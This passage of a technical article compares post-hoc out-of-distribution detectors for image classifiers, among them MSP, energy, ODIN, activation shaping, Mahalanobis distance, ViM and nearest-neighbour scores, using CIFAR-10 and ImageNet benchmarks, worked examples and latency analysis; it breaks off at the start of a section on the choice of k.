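The simplest post-hoc detectors compute their score from the ten logits alone. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the classifier's confidence, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Two later scores skip the softmax: maximum logit is just the largest logit, and energy is the logarithm of the sum of all ten exponentials. For logits z₁ to z₁₀:

- MSP = exp(max zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)
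- Maximum logit = max zᵢ
- Energy = log Σ exp(zⱼ)

A high value means ID in all three cases. The sign of the energy score is easy to get wrong because the name comes from physics, where a low energy marks a likely state. Liu and Qin put a minus sign in front of the formula in an appendix, although they also state that a low score means OOD. Used as written, their formula would accept the wrong images. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the sign given here.

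### Scoring a few sets of logits

The first row below uses the logits from the earlier softmax example.

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 and eight zeros | 84.1% | 5 | 5.17 |
| 2, 0 and eight of −3 | 84.1% | 2 | 2.17 |
| 8, 8 and eight zeros | 49.9% | 8 | 8.69 |

Each logit in the second row is 3 lower than in the first. MSP doesn't change because it depends only on the differences between logits, while maximum logit and energy both fall by 3. If a network gives generally lower logits to unfamiliar images, those two scores can detect the drop, but MSP can't.

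In the third row, two classes tie with high logits, as they might for a cat that looks like a dog. This image ranks last by MSP and first by the other two scores. The three scores satisfy MSP = exp(maximum logit − energy), so MSP measures only how far the top class stands out from the rest.

Energy always exceeds the maximum logit, but with ten classes it does so by at most log 10, or about 2.3, so the two scores tend to rank images alike. Zhang and colleagues measured AUROCs of 87.52% for maximum logit and 87.58% for energy on near-OOD, and 91.10% and 91.21% on far-OOD.

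In Liu and Qin's test, neither MSP nor energy added measurable time to the classifier's 0.53 ms. On their slower DenseNet, MSP took 0.87 ms and energy 0.90 ms. Liu and Qin warn that small devices may need large look-up tables to compute exponentials, which takes time and storage. Maximum logit avoids this because it needs only nine comparisons.

### Why energy wins one comparison and loses the other

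Energy does better than MSP in some tables but not in others, although it should be the better score because it keeps information that MSP discards. *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023), a separate paper from the one with the timings, reprints the OpenOOD v1.5 results for each CIFAR-10 test set, which makes a comparison possible.

| Average on ResNet-18 | MSP | Energy |
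|---|---|---|
| FPR95, ID-positive, four older sets | 60.78% | 44.88% |
| AUROC, four older sets | 90.14% | 91.83% |
| FPR95, OOD-positive, six OpenOOD sets | 37.21% | 48.24% |
| AUROC, six OpenOOD sets | 89.83% | 90.00% |

Energy leads by 16 points of FPR95 in the first experiment and trails by 11 in the second, where the AUROCs are almost equal. The reversal probably arises because the experiments use different conventions for FPR95, which measure opposite ends of the ROC curve. The choice of test sets doesn't explain the reversal, which also occurs on each of the three sets that appear in both experiments (SVHN, Textures and Places365).

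Under the ID-positive convention, the threshold must accept 95% of ID images, so it depends on the ID images with the lowest scores. For many of these, the classifier probably gives two classes similar probabilities. Their MSP may be close to 50%, and a threshold low enough to accept them also accepts many OOD images. Their energy can still be high, as in the third row of the logit table, so an energy detector can use a stricter threshold.

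Under the OOD-positive convention, the threshold depends on the OOD images with the highest scores. An OOD image that strongly resembles two classes has a high energy but an unremarkable MSP. Energy therefore needs a higher threshold to catch such images, which causes it to reject more valid ones. None of these papers tested this explanation image by image, but it fits both sets of results.

Better evidence comes from a DenseNet that Liu and Qin used in both papers, or at least trained with the same recipe. The AUROCs of MSP and energy on the three shared OOD sets differ by less than a point between the papers, so the networks must be very similar. The first paper counts ID images as positive. MSP's FPR95 on SVHN drops from 47% in that paper to 19% in the second, while its AUROC barely changes, so the second almost certainly follows OpenOOD and counts OOD images as positive.

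| FPR95 on DenseNet | MSP, ID-positive | Energy, ID-positive | MSP, OOD-positive | Energy, OOD-positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 47.24% | 40.61% | 19.02% | 17.41% |
| Places365 | 63.02% | 39.40% | 32.69% | 30.26% |
| Textures | 64.15% | 56.12% | 39.17% | 58.06% |

Energy leads on every set when in-distribution images are the positive class. When OOD images are the positive class, its lead on SVHN and Places365 shrinks to about two points, and it trails MSP by 19 points on Textures. The ROC curves of energy and MSP on Textures must therefore cross.

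Operators can set only the ID-positive threshold in advance, so the ID-positive figures matter more in practice, and energy has the better ones on house numbers, textures and scenes. On near-OOD images, Zhang and colleagues found an average AUROC of 88.03% for MSP and 87.58% for energy over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.46. That difference is too small to show which is better. Newer detectors also use MSP, computing it on normalised features.

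### Reshaping the features first

A detector can also use activation shaping, which alters the penultimate-layer features, reruns the last layer on them and computes the energy of the new logits.

ReAct caps features because OOD images sometimes produce a few abnormally large ones. Liu and Qin set the cap at the 90th percentile. ASH instead sets each image's lowest features to zero (for example, the bottom 85%) and multiplies the rest by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the original features divided by the sum of those it kept. SCALE, which Xu and colleagues derived from ASH, multiplies every feature by exp(r) without setting any to zero.

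Suppose the features of two images each sum to 100, and the top 15% of features account for 40 of that in the first image and 50 in the second. Then r is 2.5 for the first and 2 for the second, so SCALE multiplies their features by 12.2 and 7.4. The multiplier is larger for images whose activity is spread over many features.

Xu and colleagues explain why this should favour ID images. They model the features as draws from a bell curve, with negative values set to zero, and assume that the curve for ID images has a higher mean relative to its spread. The largest features then make up a smaller share of the total in ID images, which makes r larger and raises their energy more. Zeroing the small features reduces this advantage, because it removes a larger share of the total from ID images. Their ImageNet results were consistent with this analysis. As they raised the percentile to 85, scaling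 alone improved AUROC and zeroing alone reduced it.

The AUROCs below are all from OpenOOD test sets, with a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The SCALE figures come from Xu and colleagues for ImageNet and from Liu and Qin for CIFAR-10. All other figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Score | ImageNet near-OOD | ImageNet far-OOD | CIFAR-10 near-OOD | CIFAR-10 far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
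| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 75.3% | 78.5% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% | 82.2% | 87.9% |

All three shaping methods beat plain energy on ImageNet, by a lot on far-OOD images, but none beats it on CIFAR-10. ASH averages 77.42% over the six CIFAR-10 sets, more than twelve points below MSP.

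Activation shaping can outperform energy on CIFAR-10, but whether it does seems to depend more on the network than on the data. With a DenseNet on the same six sets, Liu and Qin measured average AUROCs of 90.02% for MSP, 92.00% for energy, 92.50% for ASH, 93.11% for ReAct and 93.62% for SCALE. On an older suite of six sets, also with a DenseNet, Xu and colleagues report an ID-positive FPR95 of 26.55% for energy, 15.05% for ASH and 12.57% for SCALE.

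The ResNet-18 may behave differently because the assumption about ID images fails there, but the cause is unclear. Liu and Qin tried adding the total size of an image's features to another score. This gained four points of AUROC on ImageNet but nothing on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, possibly because ID images don't activate this network much more strongly than OOD images do. An operator should test activation shaping on the actual classifier before relying on it.

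ReAct and ASH can also change the predicted label. In the ImageNet tests by Xu and colleagues, classification accuracy fell from 76.18% to 75.58% with ReAct and 75.51% with ASH. A system can avoid this loss by taking the label from the original logits and only the score from the altered ones. SCALE left accuracy at 76.18%. It multiplies all features by the same factor, so the order of the logits can change only because the last layer also adds a constant for each class.

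ASH and SCALE have to find the largest features of each image, but this added little latency in one set of measurements. Liu and Qin measured 0.53 ms for both on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, ASH took 7.02 ms and SCALE 7.01 ms, against 6.85 ms for MSP. Zhang and colleagues, however, list ASH among the detectors that can multiply inference time on ImageNet. The two groups used different hardware and batch sizes, and their code may also differ, but the disagreement is surprisingly large for an operation that is essentially a partial sort of a short list.

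### How ODIN works

Liang, Li and Srikant introduced ODIN in 2017. It starts from MSP, adds a temperature and then nudges the image itself:

1. Run the image through the network and note the predicted class.
2. Divide the logits by a temperature T, typically 1,000, and apply the softmax.
3. Run a backward pass to find the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability with respect to the pixel values.
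4. Move every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the probability, so that x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ log p).
5. Run the altered image x′ through the network, divide its logits by T and use the largest softmax probability as the score.

Liu and Qin set ε to 0.0014. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a third of one level on the usual scale from 0 to 255, far too small a change to see. Their printed formula subtracts the perturbation where it should add it, which would lower the probability.

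Dividing by 1,000 makes the softmax almost flat. For logits of 5, 3 and eight zeros, the top probability drops from 84.1% to 10.04%. The small differences that remain still rank the images, though in a new order. When u is close to zero, exp(u) is roughly 1 + u, and so with ten classes

top probability ≈ (1/10) × [1 + (maximum logit − average logit)/T].

At a high temperature, the score therefore ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the average logit. In the logit table, this difference is 4.2 for each of the first two rows and 6.4 for the third. The first two rows still tie, as they do under MSP, but the ambiguous image now ranks first, as it does under energy. This part of ODIN needs no gradient and adds negligible latency.

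Perturbing the input takes most of ODIN's time. To a first approximation, moving each pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the log-probability increases it by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. ODIN therefore raises the score more for images on which the network is more sensitive to small pixel changes. This improves detection only if the network is more sensitive on ID images than on OOD images, which is not guaranteed.

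### What ODIN gains for its time

Liang and colleagues reported that ODIN cut the ID-positive FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 DenseNet on Tiny ImageNet from 34.7% to 4.3%. Later results have been much less favorable. The table gives the ID-positive FPR95 that Liu and Qin measured on ResNet-18.

| OOD set | MSP | Energy | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 54.57% | 27.52% | 15.09% |
| Places365 | 62.55% | 42.80% | 41.45% |
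| Textures | 66.49% | 55.23% | 52.62% |
| SVHN | 59.51% | 53.96% | 61.71% |
| Average | 60.78% | 44.88% | 42.72% |
| Time per image | 0.53 ms | 0.53 ms | 1.34 ms |

ODIN lowers FPR95 by 18 points on average compared with MSP, but energy achieves 16 of those points without adding latency. ODIN takes 0.81 ms longer per image than energy, which makes the whole process two and a half times as slow. Its two-point advantage also depends entirely on iSUN. Without that dataset, ODIN's average FPR95 is slightly worse than energy's (51.9% against 50.7%). On DenseNet, ODIN took 3.04 ms against 0.90 ms for energy, and its average AUROC was lower (91.1% against 92.5%).

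In OpenOOD v1.5, ODIN performs worse than even MSP. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC for ODIN of 82.87% on near-OOD and 87.96% on far-OOD, compared with 88.03% and 90.73% for MSP. ODIN had a higher AUROC than MSP on only one of the six OOD sets, the handwritten digits of MNIST. ODIN's average OOD-positive FPR95 was 63.81%, compared with 37.21% for MSP.

Artefacts may account for some of the contrast. The early ODIN experiments used shrunken versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, which OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out. ODIN does best by far on iSUN, which may have similar artefacts. Liu and Qin measured an FPR95 of 3.98% on it with a DenseNet. ODIN's score depends on how the network reacts to tiny pixel changes, so it could plausibly respond to these artefacts.

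Artefacts in iSUN can't explain the conflicting results on Places365, though. ODIN's AUROC on Places365 is about three points higher than MSP's in one experiment (91.85% against 88.63%) and about four points lower in the other (85.07% against 88.92%). Both experiments used a ResNet-18.

Poor tuning may also help explain ODIN's low scores. Zhang and colleagues criticise the original ODIN work, among others, for choosing settings on the test images. They used reserved Tiny ImageNet images instead, which should remove an unearned advantage but shouldn't push ODIN far below MSP. ODIN with T = 1 and ε = 0 is identical to MSP, and a search that included this setting would very probably have picked it, because MSP beat ODIN by more than five points on the Tiny ImageNet test images. The search apparently covered only settings that were bad for this classifier, so a well-tuned ODIN may perform better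 than it did in OpenOOD, though it might be nearly the same as MSP.

ODIN's results also depend on implementation details. Between Liu and Qin's two papers, its AUROC on DenseNet rose from 82.38% to 87.67% on Textures and from 88.55% to 92.17% on Places365, although the stated values of T and ε were the same. MSP and energy changed by less than a point on those sets. In the later paper's DenseNet tests, ODIN averaged 91.78% across all six OpenOOD sets, above MSP (90.02%) but below energy (92.00%), so its loss to MSP elsewhere is at least partly due to the network.

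These results give little reason to choose ODIN for CIFAR-10. ODIN can beat MSP, but energy usually does about as well as ODIN without the tuning or the extra time and memory needed for a backward pass.

### Gradient Short-Circuit

Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, tried to keep the benefit of gradients without ODIN's second forward pass. They started from a plot of features from the final block of a ResNet-50, in which the gradients for images of street numbers looked larger and more scattered than those for CIFAR-10 images. They suspected that OOD images get their high confidence from a few features to which the predicted class is especially sensitive.

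Their detector works on features instead of pixels. It computes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to each feature, sets the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero and takes the energy of the resulting logits. To avoid running the later layers again, it estimates the new logits from the old ones:

new logits ≈ old logits + (gradients of the logits) × (change in the features).

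In timings on single images with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the detector took 1.98 times as long as MSP with this shortcut and 3.78 times as long without it. ODIN took 3.05 times as long as MSP, and energy took 1.05 times as long.

For CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues apply the method to the penultimate features, where the algebra is much simpler than they describe. Only the linear last layer comes after these features, so the gradient of a class's logit is that class's row of weights, and the estimate of the new logits is exact. The gradient is the same for every image assigned to that class, so the detector ignores a fixed list of features for each predicted class. An operator could prepare all ten lists during setup. No backward pass is necessary, and the running time should be close to that of energy, well below the 1.98 they measured.

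If all images with the same predicted class share one gradient, scattered gradients on OOD images can't explain why the detector works on CIFAR-10. It might instead work because OOD images happen to trigger the features with the largest weights, which is close to the idea behind ReAct.

On a DenseNet and six older OOD sets, Gu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 7.91% and an AUROC of 98.02%, compared with 24.57% and 93.71% for ODIN. However, those sets include iSUN and the shrunken LSUN images, which may make a detector look more accurate than it is.

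The tables also contain oddities. The paper describes all results as averages over five runs, yet its CIFAR-10 averages for MSP, energy and ASH match those of Xu and colleagues to two decimal places. In the ImageNet experiments, the rows for MSP, ODIN, energy and several other detectors are identical for two different networks. On CIFAR-100, the default version has an FPR95 of 23.15% in the main table and 25.75% in a comparison of variants, apparently with the same settings. An independent run on the OpenOOD sets would be better evidence than the published margin over ODIN, and it would be easy to do because the method is essentially ten lists of features.

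## Mahalanobis distance and ViM

The ten logits are weighted sums of 512 penultimate features, so a score based only on logits loses much of the information in those features. Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to recover some of it. During setup, both fit a compact model to the features of the training images. They then measure how poorly a new image's features fit that model.

### Distance in standard deviations

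Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, described each class by its average feature vector and all classes together by one covariance matrix. The matrix records how much the features vary around their class averages and which of them vary together. For an image with feature vector z, the detector, usually abbreviated MDS, works as follows:

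- Class mean: μ_c = the average of z over the training images of class c
- Shared covariance: Σ = the average of (z − μ_y)(z − μ_y)ᵀ over all training images, where y is the image's class
- Squared distance to class c: d_c² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)
- Score: −d_c² for the nearest class

The classes share a covariance matrix because one class usually has too few images to estimate its own reliably, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. With 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, but each CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 training images.

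Suppose a classifier has two features and two classes. Cats average (0, 0) and dogs average (12, 0). Within each class, the features vary independently, with standard deviations of 3 for the first and 1 for the second. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a class mean is then the squared difference in the first feature divided by 9, plus the squared difference in the second.

| Image | Features | Euclidean distance to the cat average | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Confidence in "cat" |
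|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 1.8 | 93.5% |
| B | (0, 3) | 3 | 9 | 99.97% |
| C | (0, 20) | 20 | 400 | 99.97% |

A is further from the cats than B by Euclidean distance, but B is further by Mahalanobis distance because cats often differ from their average by 4 in the first feature and rarely by 3 in the second.

The softmax probabilities in the last column are calculated by assuming that both classes follow bell curves, so they depend only on the difference between the squared distances to the two classes. Image C is twenty standard deviations from both averages on the second feature, which adds 400 to each squared distance and cancels out of the difference. The classifier therefore gives C the same probability of being a cat as it gives an average cat.

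Lee and colleagues justified the bell curves by noting that classes with normally distributed features and a shared covariance produce exactly a softmax classifier. The converse doesn't hold, because a softmax classifier's features can have almost any distribution. They also found that picking the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the softmax on a ResNet-34. This is evidence that the averages and covariance fit well near the middle of each class, but OOD detection depends on how well they fit far from it.

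### The original detector and the simple one

The name MDS covers two quite different detectors. The formula above uses only the penultimate features and needs one forward pass. The full version by Lee and colleagues repeats the following steps at several layers of the network:

1. Find the nearest class at this layer.
2. Run a backward pass and shift every pixel value slightly in the direction that reduces the distance to that class, much as ODIN does for softmax confidence.
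3. Run the altered image through the network and measure its distance at this layer.

The final score is a weighted sum of the layers' scores, with weights from a logistic regression fitted on validation images. Lee and colleagues measured each part's contribution on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set. The FPR95 figures below use in-distribution images as the positive class.

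| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.53% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 13.45% | 96.65% |
| MDS, one layer | 45.49% | 93.92% |
| MDS, one layer with perturbation | 7.74% | 98.30% |
| MDS, several layers | 8.55% | 98.37% |
| MDS, several layers with perturbation | 3.58% | 99.14% |

The simple version performs clearly worse than ODIN here, so the impressive results depend on the additions. In OpenOOD v1.5, though, the additions lower AUROC. Zhang and colleagues report 84.20% on near-OOD and 89.72% on far-OOD for the single-layer version, compared with 60.43% and 73.90% for the multi-layer version.

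One possible reason is that early layers respond to edges, colours and fine texture. Lee and colleagues found that these layers often separated LSUN and Tiny ImageNet from CIFAR-10 better than the last layer did, perhaps because of artefacts from shrinking the images in those sets. CIFAR-100 has no such artefacts to distinguish it from CIFAR-10. The layer weights are another possible cause, because weights that suit one kind of OOD image may not suit another. Zhang and colleagues also say that Lee and colleagues tuned settings on test images, although the latter report that tuning with training images alone preserved performance.

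### Good on house numbers, bad on scenes

In Liu and Qin's latency experiment, MDS had the lowest FPR95 on SVHN (16.77%) of any detector tested on the ordinarily trained ResNet-18, but the highest on Places365 (85.87%) by more than 20 points. Its AUROC on Places365 was 68.44%, which lowered its average AUROC across the four datasets to 86.99%, below the 90.14% of softmax confidence.

An appendix shows that this was the full version, with several layers and a perturbation of size 0.005. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested what appears to be the single-layer version on a DenseNet. This network must be very similar to Liu and Qin's DenseNet, because the energy score's FPR95 differs by less than two points between them on each shared OOD set, so the two versions can be roughly compared.

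| ID-positive FPR95 on DenseNet | MDS, one layer (Guo and colleagues) | MDS, several layers with perturbation (Liu and Qin) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 7.93% | 6.42% |
| Textures | 25.66% | 21.51% |
| iSUN | 45.52% | 9.78% |
| Places365 | 87.02% | 85.14% |

The additions help a lot on iSUN but very little elsewhere. This is consistent with the suspicion that iSUN contains artefacts, which early layers or tiny pixel changes could reveal.

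The failure on Places365 occurs with both versions, so it comes from the distance itself. The features of these scenes apparently lie within the normal spread of the training features, perhaps because CIFAR-10 photographs already contain sky, water and roads as backgrounds. The network also affects the result. On a WideResNet, a wider relative of ResNet, Guo and colleagues measured 75.29% on Places365 and 16.45% on SVHN, a smaller but still large gap.

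### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues proposed a correction in 2021, relative Mahalanobis distance (RMDS). It fits one more bell curve to all training images together, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance to it:

relative distance to class c = d_c² − d₀²

Here d₀² is the squared Mahalanobis distance to μ₀, the average of all training features, using their covariance Σ₀ around μ₀. The score is again the negative of the smallest value.

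Σ₀ equals Σ plus the covariance of the class averages. Once the features are rescaled so that Σ has a variance of 1 in every direction, Σ₀ also has a variance of 1 in any direction along which the class averages coincide. Both distances then add the same amount for that direction, so the subtraction cancels it. Ten class averages can differ along at most nine directions, so at least 503 of the 512 directions cancel exactly.

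This helps with near-OOD images because the 503 directions add a lot of noise. If ID features followed the fitted Gaussians, an image's squared distance to its own class would average 512, with a standard deviation of 32. Lying five standard deviations from the nearest class along one direction raises an OOD image's squared distance by only about 25, which is less than that standard deviation of 32. With only nine directions, the squared distance would average 9 with a standard deviation of about 4, so the same increase would be about six standard deviations.

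In OpenOOD v1.5, RMDS has a near-OOD AUROC of 89.80%, against 84.20% for single-layer MDS. The MDS figure varies so much between training runs that three runs leave some doubt about the gap, but two other results make it convincing. Guo and colleagues ran the same near-OOD test and found a larger gap, 89.3% against 80.1%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, Zhang and colleagues measured 80.15% for RMDS and 58.69% for MDS, with standard deviations of about 0.1.

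With this correction, RMDS discards the information about unusual features that motivated Mahalanobis distance, and behaves more like a score based on logits. In the two-feature example, the cat and dog averages differ only in the first feature, so the second cancels. Image C, which is twenty standard deviations from any cat or dog, therefore gets the same score as an average cat.

### ViM: a logit for "none of these"

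ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, keeps the logits and adds a measure of the feature information they leave out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed it after observing that feature-based scores do well on some OOD sets and logit-based scores on others. On an ImageNet classifier, distance from the usual feature directions detected textures well but did worse on photographs of plants and animals, which differ subtly from the known classes.

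Setup takes three steps:

1. Move the origin of the feature space to a point o, chosen so that the logits become plain weighted sums of x = z − o with no added constants.
2. Find the D directions in which the training features are largest, as measured by the eigenvalues of XᵀX, where each row of X is one training image's x. These directions span the principal subspace.
3. Compute a constant α, the average maximum logit of the training images divided by the average length of their residuals.

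The residual is the part of x outside the principal subspace. Its length is ‖Rᵀx‖, where the columns of R are the remaining directions. For networks with fewer than 768 features, *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) follows Wang and colleagues' suggestion of setting D, the number of principal directions, to half the number of features. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so 256 directions are principal and 256 are left for the residual.

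The length of the residual can't serve as a logit directly, since softmax is very sensitive to scale. Multiplying it by α gives a virtual logit, v = α‖Rᵀx‖, which on the training images has the same average as the maximum logit. ViM adds v to the ten real logits as if it belonged to an eleventh class and applies the softmax. The probability of that class is

p = exp(v) / (Σ exp(zⱼ) + exp(v))

where z₁ to z₁₀ are the ordinary logits. A high p means OOD.

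Rearranging gives 1/p − 1 = Σ exp(zⱼ) / exp(v). Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns this into

−log(1/p − 1) = v − log Σ exp(zⱼ) = v − energy.

The left side always rises with p, so ranking images by p is the same as ranking them by v − energy. Reversing the sign, so that a high score means ID, makes ViM the energy minus the scaled residual.

Suppose the training images have an average maximum logit of 10 and an average residual of 4, so α is 2.5. Three new images all have an energy of 10, so energy alone cannot distinguish them. Their residuals are 3, 4 and 6, which give virtual logits of 7.5, 10 and 15 and p values of 7.6%, 50% and 99.3%. The second image gets 50% even though its residual is average, so p is not a realistic probability that an image is OOD, and ViM needs a threshold like any other detector.

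### Results for ViM and RMDS

Liu and Qin's ResNet-18 shows where the residual helps. The FPR95 figures are ID-positive.

| OOD set | Energy | ViM | MDS, several layers with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.96% | 25.38% | 16.77% |
| Textures | 55.23% | 25.69% | 35.21% |
| iSUN | 27.52% | 30.52% | 7.56% |
| Places365 | 42.80% | 47.36% | 85.87% |
| Average | 44.88% | 32.24% | 36.35% |
| Time per image | 0.53 ms | 0.70 ms | 2.83 ms |

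Adding the residual to energy more than halves the errors on house numbers and textures but slightly increases them on both scene datasets. On their DenseNet, the increase on Places365 was larger, from 39.40% with energy to 56.97% with ViM. An ImageNet ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. ViM accepted 14.9% of textures, compared with 53.7% for energy, but 83.1% of Places images, compared with 64.9%. If the features of scenes resemble the training features, the residual has little to detect and mostly adds noise. The energy term still keeps ViM from failing as badly as MDS on CIFAR-10.

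*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reprints the OpenOOD v1.5 averages over all six OOD sets, including FPR95 with OOD images as the positive class. The table combines these averages with the AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues.

| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | FPR95, OOD-positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 48.24% |
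| MDS, one layer | 84.20% | 89.72% | 38.11% |
| RMDS | 89.80% | 92.20% | 29.86% |
| ViM | 88.68% | 93.48% | 31.65% |

RMDS leads ViM by 1.1 AUROC points on near-OOD and trails it by 1.3 on far-OOD, with all standard deviations below 0.3. Their formulas suggest this pattern, because RMDS keeps only the directions that separate the classes, along which a wolf differs from a dog, while ViM also uses directions in which a digit or a texture may be unlike any training image. RMDS also has the higher near-OOD AUROC on the three other ID datasets in OpenOOD v1.5, and ViM has the higher far-OOD AUROC on two of them. The nearest-neighbour detector beats both on near-OOD for CIFAR-10.

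Published averages for MDS are worth checking, because in the main table of Liu and Qin's neural-collapse paper, the average at the end of the MDS row does not match the row's entries. Zhang and colleagues' group averages work out to a mean AUROC of 87.88% over the six sets, the same figure that Park and colleagues give.

### How much arithmetic the scores need

With 512 features and ten classes, the classifier's last layer takes 5,120 multiplications. Single-layer MDS computes d_c² for each of the ten classes, and each computation takes 262,656 multiplications, with 512 × 512 for the matrix-vector product and 512 for the dot product that follows.

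Most of that work is avoidable. Σ⁻¹ can be split into WᵀW, where the matrix W rescales the features so that Mahalanobis distance becomes ordinary distance. The detector multiplies z by W once and compares the result with ten stored vectors Wμ_c. RMDS can save even more work because 503 directions cancel, so it only needs to project z onto the remaining nine.

| Detector | Multiplications, formula as written | Multiplications, rearranged |
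|---|---|---|
| MDS, one layer | 2,626,560 | 267,264 |
| RMDS | 2,889,216 | 4,716 |
| ViM | 131,329 | 131,329 |

ViM needs 512 × 256 multiplications for the residual's coordinates, 256 for their squares and one for α. Wang and colleagues say its overhead is comparable to the last layer's. This is true for an ImageNet ResNet-50, whose last layer has 1,000 outputs, but on CIFAR-10 ViM needs about 26 times as many multiplications as the last layer.

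None of these numbers is large compared with the roughly 550 million multiplications in a ResNet-18 forward pass. Memory use is also modest, at about 1.1 megabytes (267,264 numbers) for rearranged MDS and about half that for ViM. Zhang and colleagues class MDS as memory-intensive because it needs the features of the training images, but it needs them only during setup.

### What the 2.83 milliseconds measure

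Liu and Qin report far longer times for MDS than these counts suggest. They also overstate ViM's latency in their text, where they say it takes 0.70 ms more than their own detector. In their table, 0.70 ms is the total time, and the classifier alone takes 0.53 ms, so ViM adds 0.17 ms, or 32%. On DenseNet it adds 0.08 ms.

MDS adds 2.30 ms on ResNet-18 and 6.68 ms on DenseNet. ODIN, which perturbs the image only once, adds 0.81 ms and 2.17 ms, about a third as much on both networks. One would expect this ratio if MDS spends most of its added time perturbing the image separately for several layers. The distance formula is hard to credit for the difference, because the time it takes to compute doesn't depend on how long a forward pass takes.

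The 2.83 ms almost certainly reflects the full 2018 detector and is a poor guide to the speed of single-layer MDS. Guo and colleagues timed what seems to be the single-layer version on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with a DenseNet. Extracting the features took 218.42 seconds, and scoring brought the total to 221.53 seconds, an increase of 1.4%, or 0.31 ms per image. Their classifier took about 22 ms per image, far longer than Liu and Qin's, so the two sets of times are not comparable. Still, single-layer MDS on Liu and Qin's hardware would probably take closer to ViM's 0.70 ms than to 2.83 ms. Switching to it would mean giving up the accuracy reported for the full version, especially on iSUN.

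A detector's implementation can affect its running time as much as its formula does. On ImageNet, Park and colleagues found that RMDS needed a lot of computation both in setup and at inference, and that ViM took a long time to set up. Much of the computation RMDS does at inference may go into distances along directions whose contributions cancel.

Guo and colleagues' detector adjusts the covariance for every image by subtracting f fᵀ, where f is the part of the image's features outside the principal subspace. This makes the distance more sensitive in the direction in which that image is unusual. With DenseNet, its FPR95 averaged 14.63% across six older OOD sets, against 47.64% for plain Mahalanobis distance. Most of the gain came from first scaling every feature vector to the same length, which alone lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance to 18.86%.

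The detector added about 1.7 ms per image because the code inverts a new matrix each time. A standard identity, which Guo and colleagues use in one of their proofs, makes this unnecessary:

(Σ − f fᵀ)⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + (Σ⁻¹f)(Σ⁻¹f)ᵀ / (1 − fᵀΣ⁻¹f)

With Σ⁻¹ stored in advance, the adjustment needs only one more matrix-vector multiplication and a few short sums, so its latency could drop close to that of ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

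## Nearest-neighbour distance (KNN)

Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class's features follow a bell curve. Sun and colleagues checked this assumption with a standard statistical test and rejected it for every class at the 5% significance level. Their detector, KNN (k nearest neighbours), makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It stores the features of every training image and measures how far a new image's features are from the closest stored ones.

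During setup, the network processes all 50,000 training images once. The detector divides each vector of 512 penultimate features by its own length and stores the result. For each new image it then takes four steps:

1. Compute the image's features and divide them by their length in the same way.
2. Measure the Euclidean distance to each of the 50,000 stored vectors.
3. Find the k-th smallest distance, r_k. Sun and colleagues use k = 50 for CIFAR-10.
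4. Use −r_k as the score and accept the image if the score reaches the threshold.

The threshold should be set using ID images outside the stored set, because each stored image is its own nearest neighbour, which makes the distances too small. The score does not use class labels, so an image's 50 neighbours can come from several classes.

### Why the features need normalising

Dividing a vector by its length leaves only its direction. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the nearest neighbours are the training images whose vectors are closest in direction.

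Without normalisation, long feature vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose an ID image and its nearest neighbour both have feature vectors of length 10, with an angle of 30° between them. The distance between them is 5.2. An OOD image with a vector of length 2 is only 2.6 from a stored vector of length 3, even though the angle between them is 60°, so the OOD image wrongly appears closer to the stored data than the ID image does. After normalisation, the distances are 0.52 for the ID image and 1 for the OOD image, so the ID image is correctly the closer one.

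Sun and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet, where ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images. Normalising the vectors lowered the ID-positive FPR95 by 61 points, to about 38%. Without normalisation, the detector must therefore have accepted about 99% of OOD images, more than the 95% expected from random scores.

They did not repeat the test on CIFAR-10, where the effect could be smaller if ID and OOD features have similar lengths. However, Guo and colleagues found that normalisation greatly improved detection with Mahalanobis distance on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet.

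### What k does

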